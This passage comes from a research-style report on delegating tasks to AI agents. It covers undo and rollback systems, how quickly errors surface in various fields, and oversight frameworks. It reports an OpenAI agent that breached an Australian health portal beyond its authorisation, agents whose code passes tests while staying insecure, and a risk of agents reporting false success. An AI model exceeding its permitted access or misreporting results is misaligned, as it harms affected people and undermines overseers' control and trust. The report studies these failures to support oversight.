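Researchers have adapted these database methods to agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, counts rollback in 27 of 435 entries and reports that researchers almost never measure whether recovery works. *SagaLLM* (2025), an early proposal, applies sagas to plans carried out by several agents, and can compensate for a single operation or a whole workflow. According to *POLAR* (2026), *SagaLLM* relies on a language model to write the compensating steps, so these may be wrong too. The STRATUS system keeps a list of the agent's actions and has a separate undo agent reverse them. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before anyone approves an action, which lets a reviewer see when there are none.

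#### Returning to an earlier point

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on 82 long programming assignments. The system saves the project's files and the agent's working text together before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a short note about what went wrong.

GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without this system and 87.8% with it. The researchers also gave the agent another chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the same state. It recovered in 30% of them with rollback and 8% without. The three parts depended on one another. Success fell to 43.9% when the system restored only the agent's text but not the files, and to 51.2% when it left out the note, both lower than without rollback.

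One assignment shows why it is hard to carry on after a mistake without undoing it. An agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and preserve six deliberately damaged test files. A wrong setting made a tool overwrite the files with valid images. An agent without rollback made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files but lost its repairs. An agent with rollback returned to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

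These results come from the most favorable conditions for undo. The system restores only files in the project folder and can't undo a network request or a sent message. After each attempt, a checking program also reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. Without such a program, an agent that doesn't detect its failure would have no reason to go back. The runs had no limit on time or computing, so the gain might be smaller if these were limited.

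#### Holding effects until a check

Cordon works on a copy of the files and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks the changes and the outbox together, then commits or discards everything. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 workflows designed to contain one. Methods modelled on existing safeguards stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kind of combined risk that Cordon looks for, so the result is little evidence that it would stop harms they did not anticipate.

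When the system paused for approval and always received it, average task time rose moderately, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. When approval for risky steps was refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the tasks ended sooner. Discarding a failed agent's changes took about four milliseconds, and work resumed correctly in all 15 trials. On ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded about as often as before.

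Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, a system that carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds irreversible actions until everything else has succeeded. To test this, they ran workflows that failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout, and counted how often an email was sent that should not have been.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
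|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix with the email labelled wrongly | 300 |
| Returning to a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods sent every valid email. Two older methods also let no wrong emails through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result with the wrong label matters most in practice, because classification schemes still differ on whether a message is compensable or irreversible.

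In ordinary recovery, Atomix had no clear advantage over the simpler method of returning to a saved state. When 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leftovers or duplicates, and the simpler method completed 16. The other methods completed at most two.

Holding an email creates its own risk. The agent receives a reply that the email is queued. If the agent then tells the customer that the email was sent, and the system later discards the email, the agent has reported a false success. The harness should therefore send the final outcome to the agent before the agent reports to anyone.

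#### When the confirmation gets lost

The duplicate refunds arose because the agent couldn't tell whether a payment had gone through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in 12 simulated business workflows, including subscription payments, wire transfers and database changes. A service carried out the agent's request, but the agent never received confirmation. A run counted as a recovery only if the agent finished the task without repeating the action.

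Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete, averaged over three recovery methods. Simple retries repeated the action in 53% of all trials. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, recovering in about 21% of cases with simple retries.

Unique keys raised the newer models' recovery rate only to 33%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services discard repeated requests, recovery rose to 97% with no duplicates. The model was the same in both tests, so most of the difference came from the services. The tests covered only 12 workflows, so the exact rates could be quite different for other tasks.

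When the failure occurs matters as much as the recovery method. If the request never reached the service, retrying was safe, and the newer models recovered in about 78% of cases. On four workflows that a failure could interrupt halfway, retries and keys never worked. Checking the service's state before retrying worked in 26% of cases, all from one workflow. In another, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the agent could not remove it. An agent therefore needs both a way to see a partial change and permission to repair it.

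### What undo cannot reach

Undo can't take back a disclosure, such as a refund email that contains another customer's address. Only a check or a delay before sending helps. The same is true of any message that someone has acted on, such as a meeting cancellation that led people to change their travel plans.

Restoring one system can also make it inconsistent with others. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its database lost newer customers, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the records. Gradual errors can be harder to undo than a deletion, which happens at a known moment. Suppose an agent edits 3,000 customer records over two weeks and gets 60 wrong. Restoring the earlier copy would correct the 60 but also remove 2,940 good edits and everything the staff had changed since. Correcting only the 60 requires a record of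 each change and some way to tell which were wrong, and each wrong edit may already have affected invoices or letters.

Undo can also expire before anyone finds a silent error. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay would have been long enough for a company that noticed within minutes, but it would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopened. With the weekly audits and two-hour repairs of the earlier example, only 27% of errors could be undone within a 48-hour window. Undoing them all would require a window of a week and two hours. Longer windows have drawbacks, such as using more storage and keeping personal data that someone asked the company to erase.

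### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People may check less if they believe they can reverse any mistake. This is reasonable for actions that are reversible, because it frees attention for the ones that aren't. It becomes a problem when people also check less for errors they will find too late to reverse.

The expected-loss formula shows that a small drop in checking can cancel the benefit of an undo button. Suppose that people catch 90% of failures in time, and that a caught failure costs $20 and a missed one $5,000. The average loss is then $518 per failure. An undo button that cuts the cost of a caught failure to $5 reduces the average to about $505. But if the button also makes people check less, so that they catch only 85% of failures, the average rises to about $754. The button saves money only if people still catch more than about 89.7% of failures.

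Undo is much more useful if it lengthens the recovery window. With the weekly audit, extending the window from 24 to 48 hours doubles the share of errors that someone can still repair. Auditing only every two weeks would cancel that benefit.

How people respond to being able to undo actions is an open question. The tests of Cordon, Atomix, AgentRewind and UndoBench measured what the systems recovered, not whether supervisors became less attentive. Research on automation complacency makes some loss of attention plausible, especially if undo works every time people try it. A simple precaution is to show the deadline beside the undo button, so people know when a mistake will become permanent.

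## How quickly errors surface in different fields of work

A time-limited undo option helps only if someone learns of the error before the limit expires, and how soon errors surface depends heavily on the kind of work. The table compares five fields. The times are rough judgements based mainly on the cases below.

| Field and error | What reveals it | Who sees it first | After how long | What people can then repair |
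|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: faulty step in a formal proof | Proof checker | The author or AI agent | Seconds to minutes | The proof |
| Mathematics: formal statement with the wrong meaning | Expert reading | Other mathematicians | Days to years | The statement and results built on it |
| Software: code that doesn't work | Tests | The developer | Minutes | The code |
| Software: working but insecure code | Security review or attack | Possibly the attacker | Months, or never | The code, but not a data leak |
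| Medicine: false alarm | Further examination | Doctor and patient | Usually weeks | Most of it, apart from worry and needless procedures |
| Medicine: missed finding | Symptoms or a later scan | Often the patient | Months to years, or never | Sometimes too little |
| Law: invented citation | Looking it up | Opponent or judge | Days to weeks | The court filing |
| Law: missed authority | Independent research | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps never | Little after the appeal deadline |
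| Public administration and finance: wrong record or decision | Complaint, audit or lawsuit | Often the person harmed, without proof | Months to decades | Money and records, but not lost years |

### Mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write out every definition and step of a proof. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if one does not. An author can leave a gap only by using a marked placeholder, which triggers a warning. The check therefore exposes faulty steps, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote them.

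Companies could let AI agents search for proofs for days at a time in 2026 partly because a faulty proof can be rejected before anyone relies on it. A rejected attempt uses computing time but does little other harm. An agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 is still useful if the remaining attempt passes the check.

Errors in ordinary proofs can last much longer. Around 1990 the mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a result that was false. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but was unable to identify the faulty step. Voevodsky later wrote that he had remained sure of the result until 2013, by which time he was a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

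A proof checker does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement whose author overlooks this may be true for the wrong reason. Contradictory assumptions are worse because any conclusion follows from them. If a theorem assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 4, Lean will accept a proof of whatever the theorem concludes.

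In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Problem 124 from a collection of Paul Erdős's questions. The search took about six hours, and Lean checked the result in about a minute. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the formal version allowed the number 1 as a building block, which made it easier than the problem Erdős and three co-authors had published in 1996. The proof was correct, but it didn't settle the harder problem. Mathematicians found the mismatch quickly because the statement was short, public and interesting to experts. A theorem that depends on hundreds of new definitions has many more places where such a mistake could occur, and fewer people would be able to find it.

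### Software

Programmers can run tests that expose many faults within minutes, and use version control to restore earlier code. But a test covers only the behaviour its author thought of, so it can miss security flaws that appear when someone deliberately uses the software in a different way.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that involved either rewriting insecure code or repairing known flaws. Automatic screening of 1,030 usable runs found 252 pieces of code that passed the available functional checks but looked insecure. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it. The reviewers rated 22 of the 170 as critical.

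In one task, a program built a command from outside input and passed it to the operating system, so an attacker could add commands of their own. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Several of the systems had a second agent to review the code, but it rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. The systems also tended to leave the same weaknesses on the same tasks. At least three of them left the same type of weakness on 26 tasks, which account for 107 of the 170 cases. This may be because all seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, although the shared tasks and prompts could also have contributed.

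The 170 cases are 17% of the runs, but this is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find rarer kinds of failure, the model is old, and the screening could not catch every weakness.

Newer models still often write code that works but is insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose instructions never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the highest rate of code that was both working and secure was 25.1%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.

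The published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol imply that about 72% of its working solutions were insecure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), 79.3% of the working solutions from the agent that solved the most tasks were insecure. The two tests use different tasks, so the small difference is weak evidence of progress. Both tests also start from code with a history of vulnerabilities, and the insecure share would probably be lower for ordinary code.

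Results also varied with the kind of weakness. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure when the weakness concerned memory, compared with 0.7% when the program had to avoid revealing information. The usual defence against memory weaknesses is a local check, such as whether an index falls outside a list. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include such checks as part of writing good code, whereas deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program.

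Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%, and barely reduced how often its code worked. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points, and a fourth gained only one. Even with the added sentence, most of the code was still insecure or didn't work.

These experiments don't measure how long such flaws stay hidden in use. The first person to notice one may be an attacker with no reason to report it. A developer who then learns of the flaw can correct the code, but can't take back data the attacker has already copied. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the flaw was there from the start.

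### Medicine

Doctors usually discover a false alarm on a screening test within weeks, because a positive result leads to more tests. After a negative result, nobody checks again until symptoms appear or the next screening is due, so a missed disease goes undetected at least until then.

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, measured both kinds of error in breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest.

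To count possible misses, the researchers waited two years for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, a difference small enough to be chance. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced after more than two years, and some might never have caused harm. The higher share of cancers found at screening therefore overstates how many errors the AI prevented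 within the two-year period.

Not all interval cancers are errors, since some tumours grow after the screening or are invisible on the image, but they are the best available sign of a miss. The delay in counting them affects anyone deciding whether to delegate. The trial's first results, in 2023, covered cancers found, false alarms and radiologists' workload, but evidence about missed cancers took more than two years longer. A hospital without such follow-up would see the false alarms in its own records and could easily conclude that they were the main problem.

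Patients who can read their records catch some errors. In the American survey of patients who read their doctors' notes, some noticed that a note named the wrong eye for surgery. But few patients could find a tumour on their own scan. Doctors are the obvious people to check for such errors, but experiments show that wrong AI advice can mislead them too.

### Law

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim in New York, the passenger's lawyers filed a document on 1 March that relied on several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find those decisions. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. The judge later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

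The airline's lawyers could expose the error because they had access to the same legal databases, knew how to use them and had a client who would benefit. A citation is also easy to check because it names a court, a date and a page. The filing didn't mislead anyone for long, but the other side and the court had to spend time on it.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions, and Charlotin said the rate had risen from about two a week early that year to two or three a day. The database includes only cases in which a court addressed the problem, so it omits fabrications that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly withdrew.

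Omissions can be hard to spot because they give the reader nothing to look up. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for the rape of a child when the victim survives, partly because so few jurisdictions allowed it. The Court counted the federal government among those that did not. Within days, a military law blogger pointed out that Congress had authorised the penalty for members of the armed forces in 2006. The parties' lawyers, the outside groups that filed arguments and the justices had all missed it. The Court refused to rehear the case.

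That omission involved no AI and came to light quickly because the decision was national news. A routine contract dispute gets no such attention. If an AI tool fails to find a helpful precedent, the client's lawyer sees a plausible list of other cases and may stop looking. American ethics rules require opposing lawyers to disclose a precedent that directly hurts their own case only if they know of it and it comes from a court whose decisions bind the judge. In most federal civil cases, the losing side has 30 days after the judgment to appeal. A lawyer who finds the precedent a year later is usually too late to correct the error.

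### Public administration

#### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that the British Post Office began introducing in its branches in 1999. It recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Software faults sometimes made that figure too high, so the branch appeared to be missing money. The Post Office generally required the branch operators, called sub-postmasters, to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

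The operators could see the shortfalls from the start. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued, and in 2007 the High Court ordered Castleton to pay about £26,000 plus £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

Operators could see the total but not the data needed to explain it. Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. The people harmed by the failure could see it, but the organisation able to correct it treated their reports as excuses or signs of theft.

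In December 2019, about 20 years after the Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the branch operator's knowledge. Parliament quashed most of the operators' remaining convictions in 2024, and compensation had passed £1 billion by mid-2025. The public inquiry reported that year that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

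#### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of the OpenAI agent's breach of its health-statistics portal about 12 weeks after it happened. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, had been assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, with no account or password.

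The portal's own software also failed silently, producing reports normally while accepting commands from outsiders. The agency, Services Australia, confirmed the weakness only after OpenAI described it.

OpenAI sent its report to an email address for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. These delays were much shorter than the 83 days that passed before OpenAI sent the report, but they show that a report is useful only once it reaches someone who recognises its importance.

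The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had viewed patients' records or personal information. Patients could not check this themselves. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The developer's own review uncovered this breach, so earlier cases may have gone undetected.

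### Credit decisions that nobody can reproduce

A rejected loan applicant may suspect an error but be unable to prove it. If the lender has replaced the system that made the decision, it may be unable to prove the error either. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses the term "verifiability gap" for the difference between the evidence an auditor needs and the evidence a lender has kept.

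To isolate the effect of a software update, Han used an ordinary statistical model instead of an AI agent. The model estimated each applicant's risk on a scale from 0 to 1. A score below 0.45 meant approval, 0.55 or more meant denial, and anything in between went to a person. Han then retrained the model on more data, without changing its code or the cutoffs. The two versions were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 applications.

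The old version gave one applicant a score of 0.5580, above the 0.5500 cutoff for denial. The new version gave a score of 0.5488, below the cutoff, so it sent the application to a person. An auditor with only the new version could not reproduce the denial, and the new version's explanation would concern a different decision. With the old version, Han could reproduce the score and confirm that changing each of the stated reasons would have reversed the denial.

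Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case. Each of the later two differed from the first on three cases, always towards caution, but they changed different cases. These results concern whether anyone can investigate such changes, since a lender that rents an AI model from another company may not be able to keep the old version. They don't show which version was right, and a changed decision isn't necessarily a corrected error.

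Reaching the same decision every time is also weak evidence that the decision was sound. Han gave 32 real applications to a small Llama model with its random variation turned off. The model approved all 32 applicants, so its records were identical every time and it scored perfectly for reproducibility. The older statistical model had denied 12 of them.

### Who can see and contest the record

These delays seem to depend less on how technical the work is than on who has the evidence. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* could look up every citation and exposed the invented ones in two weeks. Horizon's operators had at least as strong a reason to find the error but lacked the data, and it took them about 20 years. The Australian agency depended on a disclosure from the company whose agent had broken in. Errors lasted longest where the people harmed could not see the full record or get anyone to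 treat their objections as evidence.

Access to the work exposes an error only if someone has the skill to recognise it and a reason to look for it. Any mathematician could read Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper, and the military law missed in *Kennedy* was public. One prominent case from each field also can't establish a general rule. Horizon is famous partly because it lasted so long, while a benefits office that corrects a wrong payment the next day attracts no attention.

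The Horizon case suggests why individual objections can fail even when they are correct. Each operator saw the losses at one branch, where theft or carelessness was a plausible explanation. The same complaint from many unconnected branches would have pointed to the software, but many operators recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. A joint lawsuit by 555 claimants eventually brought their cases together.

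## Rules for deciding which tasks to hand over

Before delegating a task, someone has to judge how its errors would be noticed and whether that would be soon enough. Early rules for dividing work between people and machines mostly left this out, because they were based only on how well each could do the task.

### From abilities to consequences

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues wrote a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. It listed six abilities in which people did better than the machines of the time, including recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. It also listed five in which machines were better, including reacting quickly, calculating and repeating a routine task. Engineers took the list as a rule for function allocation, under which each task should go to whichever does it better.

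The list by Fitts and colleagues does not cover whether anyone would notice a mistake or could undo it, although elsewhere in their report they warned against assuming that a person could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. AI models now match or surpass people at several of the six abilities the list assigns to humans, so following it would mean handing over many tasks whose failures nobody would catch.

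Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a more detailed scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each part to a different degree, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the upper levels matter most for silent failures.

| Level | What the computer does |
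|---|---|
| 5 | Acts only if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

A booking agent might search for fares at level 8 but pay for a ticket at level 5. To choose a level, designers first consider its effects on the operator, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors could do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised against high levels for risky decisions unless people would have no time to respond.

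They defined risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Unlike the expected-loss formula, this definition leaves out the chance of catching the error in time. Their model accounts for detection through the operator's complacency and awareness, but it does not treat reversibility separately.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the whole approach of dividing tasks according to whether people or machines do them better. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that handing a task to a machine always changes the rest of the work, because it creates new tasks, such as monitoring the machine, and gives people new weaknesses. In their view, designers should therefore worry less about who does what and more about whether people can see what the automation is doing and redirect it.

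This objection affects any estimate of how often people will detect errors. In the engine-monitoring experiment, people caught 70% of malfunctions when they watched for them directly but less than 40% when they supervised an automated monitor. A manager who assumes that staff will catch an agent's errors as often as they catch their own will probably be too optimistic. Dekker and Woods gave advice on designing automation but no rule for choosing tasks, so a manager still needs other criteria.

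### Frameworks for AI agents

Recent frameworks give failure a much larger role. Partnership on AI published its report on failure detection in September 2025, and two more frameworks followed in February 2026. *Intelligent AI Delegation* presents one, and *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) presents the other, the Human-AI Integration Framework, designed for office and software teams.

| Framework | Main criteria | What the criteria decide |
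|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Stakes, reversibility and affordances | How much real-time failure detection an agent needs |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Eleven task properties, including criticality, verifiability and reversibility | Permissions, monitoring and the response to a failure |
| Bara | How well defined and verifiable the task is, the consequences of an error, and the AI's record on that kind of task | One of four tiers of autonomy, or a ban on using AI |

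All three frameworks are proposals whose criteria draw on earlier research. None has been shown to reduce harm, and Bara leaves field tests to future work.

#### Checking the result

Tomašev and colleagues set the strictest verification requirement. In their "contract-first decomposition", the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the delegator divides the task into smaller parts until each part has a suitable test.

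Testing each part separately works well for a computer program made of testable functions. It works less well when a failure comes from how the parts work together. The GPS receiver and the autopilot on the Royal Majesty, for example, might each have passed a separate test of its design, so the delegator also needs to test the whole result.

Checking takes time as well. Bara suggests reserving 30 to 60% of the effort on a closely supervised task for validation. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, predictable tasks of little importance from their procedure because the checks could cost more than the task is worth.

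#### Undoing the action

Reversibility affects both what an agent may do and what happens after a failure. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would grant permission only for the duration of the task and require a person's approval where appropriate. If a reversible part of a job fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent, but it should stop or call a person if the part is important and irreversible. A silent failure triggers none of these responses, and a reversible task may become irreversible while the failure goes unnoticed.

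Bara does not rate reversibility separately. A "low" consequence means an internal error that people can correct, and a "high" one means legal, financial, safety or reputational harm. This makes the table of tiers simpler, but it does not distinguish an expensive error that leaves a long time for recovery from one that is immediately permanent.

Partnership on AI adds affordances, meaning what an agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one with a fixed procedure. The PocketOS deletion shows why this is useful. The task would have seemed fairly safe if judged only by its own properties, because the danger came from the access token that the agent found.

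#### Earning and losing autonomy

In Bara's first tier, a person does the work with AI assistance. In the second, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. In the third, a person reviews only a sample, at first 20%, and in the fourth, people mostly handle exceptions and periodic audits. A task needs at least three successful work cycles to reach the second tier, five more to reach the third and eight more to reach the fourth, which takes at least 32 weeks with two-week cycles. After a critical error, the task moves down immediately, and any team member can trigger the move without approval.

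Slow promotion is sensible, but the number of independently checked tasks would be a better threshold than the number of cycles. A team that delegates ten tasks per cycle and samples 20% of them will check only 16 tasks in eight cycles. An agent that fails silently on 5% of tasks has a 44% chance of producing no failures in that sample. Unless automated checks find the errors, it could then move to the fourth tier with no recorded failures.

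A good record is evidence only about the kind of task that produced it. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, uses customer billing as an example. An agent that answers questions about invoices well may still mishandle a customer who reports financial hardship, even though both requests arrive in the same inbox. Holmström proposes a written "delegation contract" for each workflow, which specifies what the agent may do, what evidence it needs and when it must stop. A manager would renew the contract after changes such as a model update or a new billing policy. This would address a common way that agents gain authority unnoticed, which is when someone adds a "send" button to a tool that previously only wrote drafts.

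### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

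That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, and the share of jobs that contain one is probably much larger than 0.8%. If a job takes 50 calls and irreversible ones are spread evenly, 33% of jobs would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower the figure. The 0.8% also excludes actions that someone could have reversed at the time but became permanent because nobody noticed an error.

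The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound because, in manual checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no involvement but sometimes reported involvement that did not exist. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Human involvement does not mean that anyone checked the particular action.

#### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent from start to stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

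Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder, a news site, stresses that experienced users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative about silent failures. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these problems are visible while the agent works. The study did not measure how often users let a wrong result through, so the rise in interruptions does not show that supervision improved.

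The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises its uncertainty, but it would not have helped with the flight booked for 9/4 if the agent never considered that the date had two meanings.

The data are also limited to one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls. Longer jobs make more calls, so they count for more. Researchers could not tell real actions from tests or see reviews that took place outside the records. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering an agent as it works. A single "human involved" category cannot show which of these took place.

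### What users want to approve

Users' own preferences depend on more than the stakes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wish to approve first |
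|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and many objected even though they considered the text adequate. One had told the agent to send the email and still expected to see the final version first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning the user regrets that the agent acted rather than how well it acted.

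The researchers' explanation is that irreversibility combined with an effect on someone else matters more than stakes alone. The submission check shows why irreversibility by itself cannot explain the ratings. The researchers had labelled it irreversible too, but the agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything, so "reversible" would be a better label for what the agent did.

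The evidence is limited. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview, so students were partly reacting to one product's design. The email task also received the lowest rating for success, 3.70, which could explain some of the lost trust. Students strongly wanted to approve the email, but their wish to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks, so people who want an approval button may not read carefully before pressing it.

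### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In the 2024 text, these include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. The rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

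The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, interpret and override the output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The law does not generally require a person to approve each result. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, is an exception. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

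Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in earlier experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act for neglecting how a system's design and setting cause the bias.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversight and inform the people affected by AI-assisted decisions. Six months is short for public administration, where errors can take years to surface. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence before a wrongly refused claimant finds a lawyer.

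Organisations may also struggle to obtain suitable records. A Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that current software for building agents does not consistently produce the records needed to monitor them. Discussing the Act, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators assume mature monitoring systems that do not yet exist.

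### A short decision procedure

The criteria above fit into five steps:

1. Divide the job wherever the possible harm or the available evidence changes. Drafting an email and sending it are separate tasks.
2. Estimate the harm if the agent made the same mistake in every case and nobody noticed. If it would be small, delegate the task without further checks.
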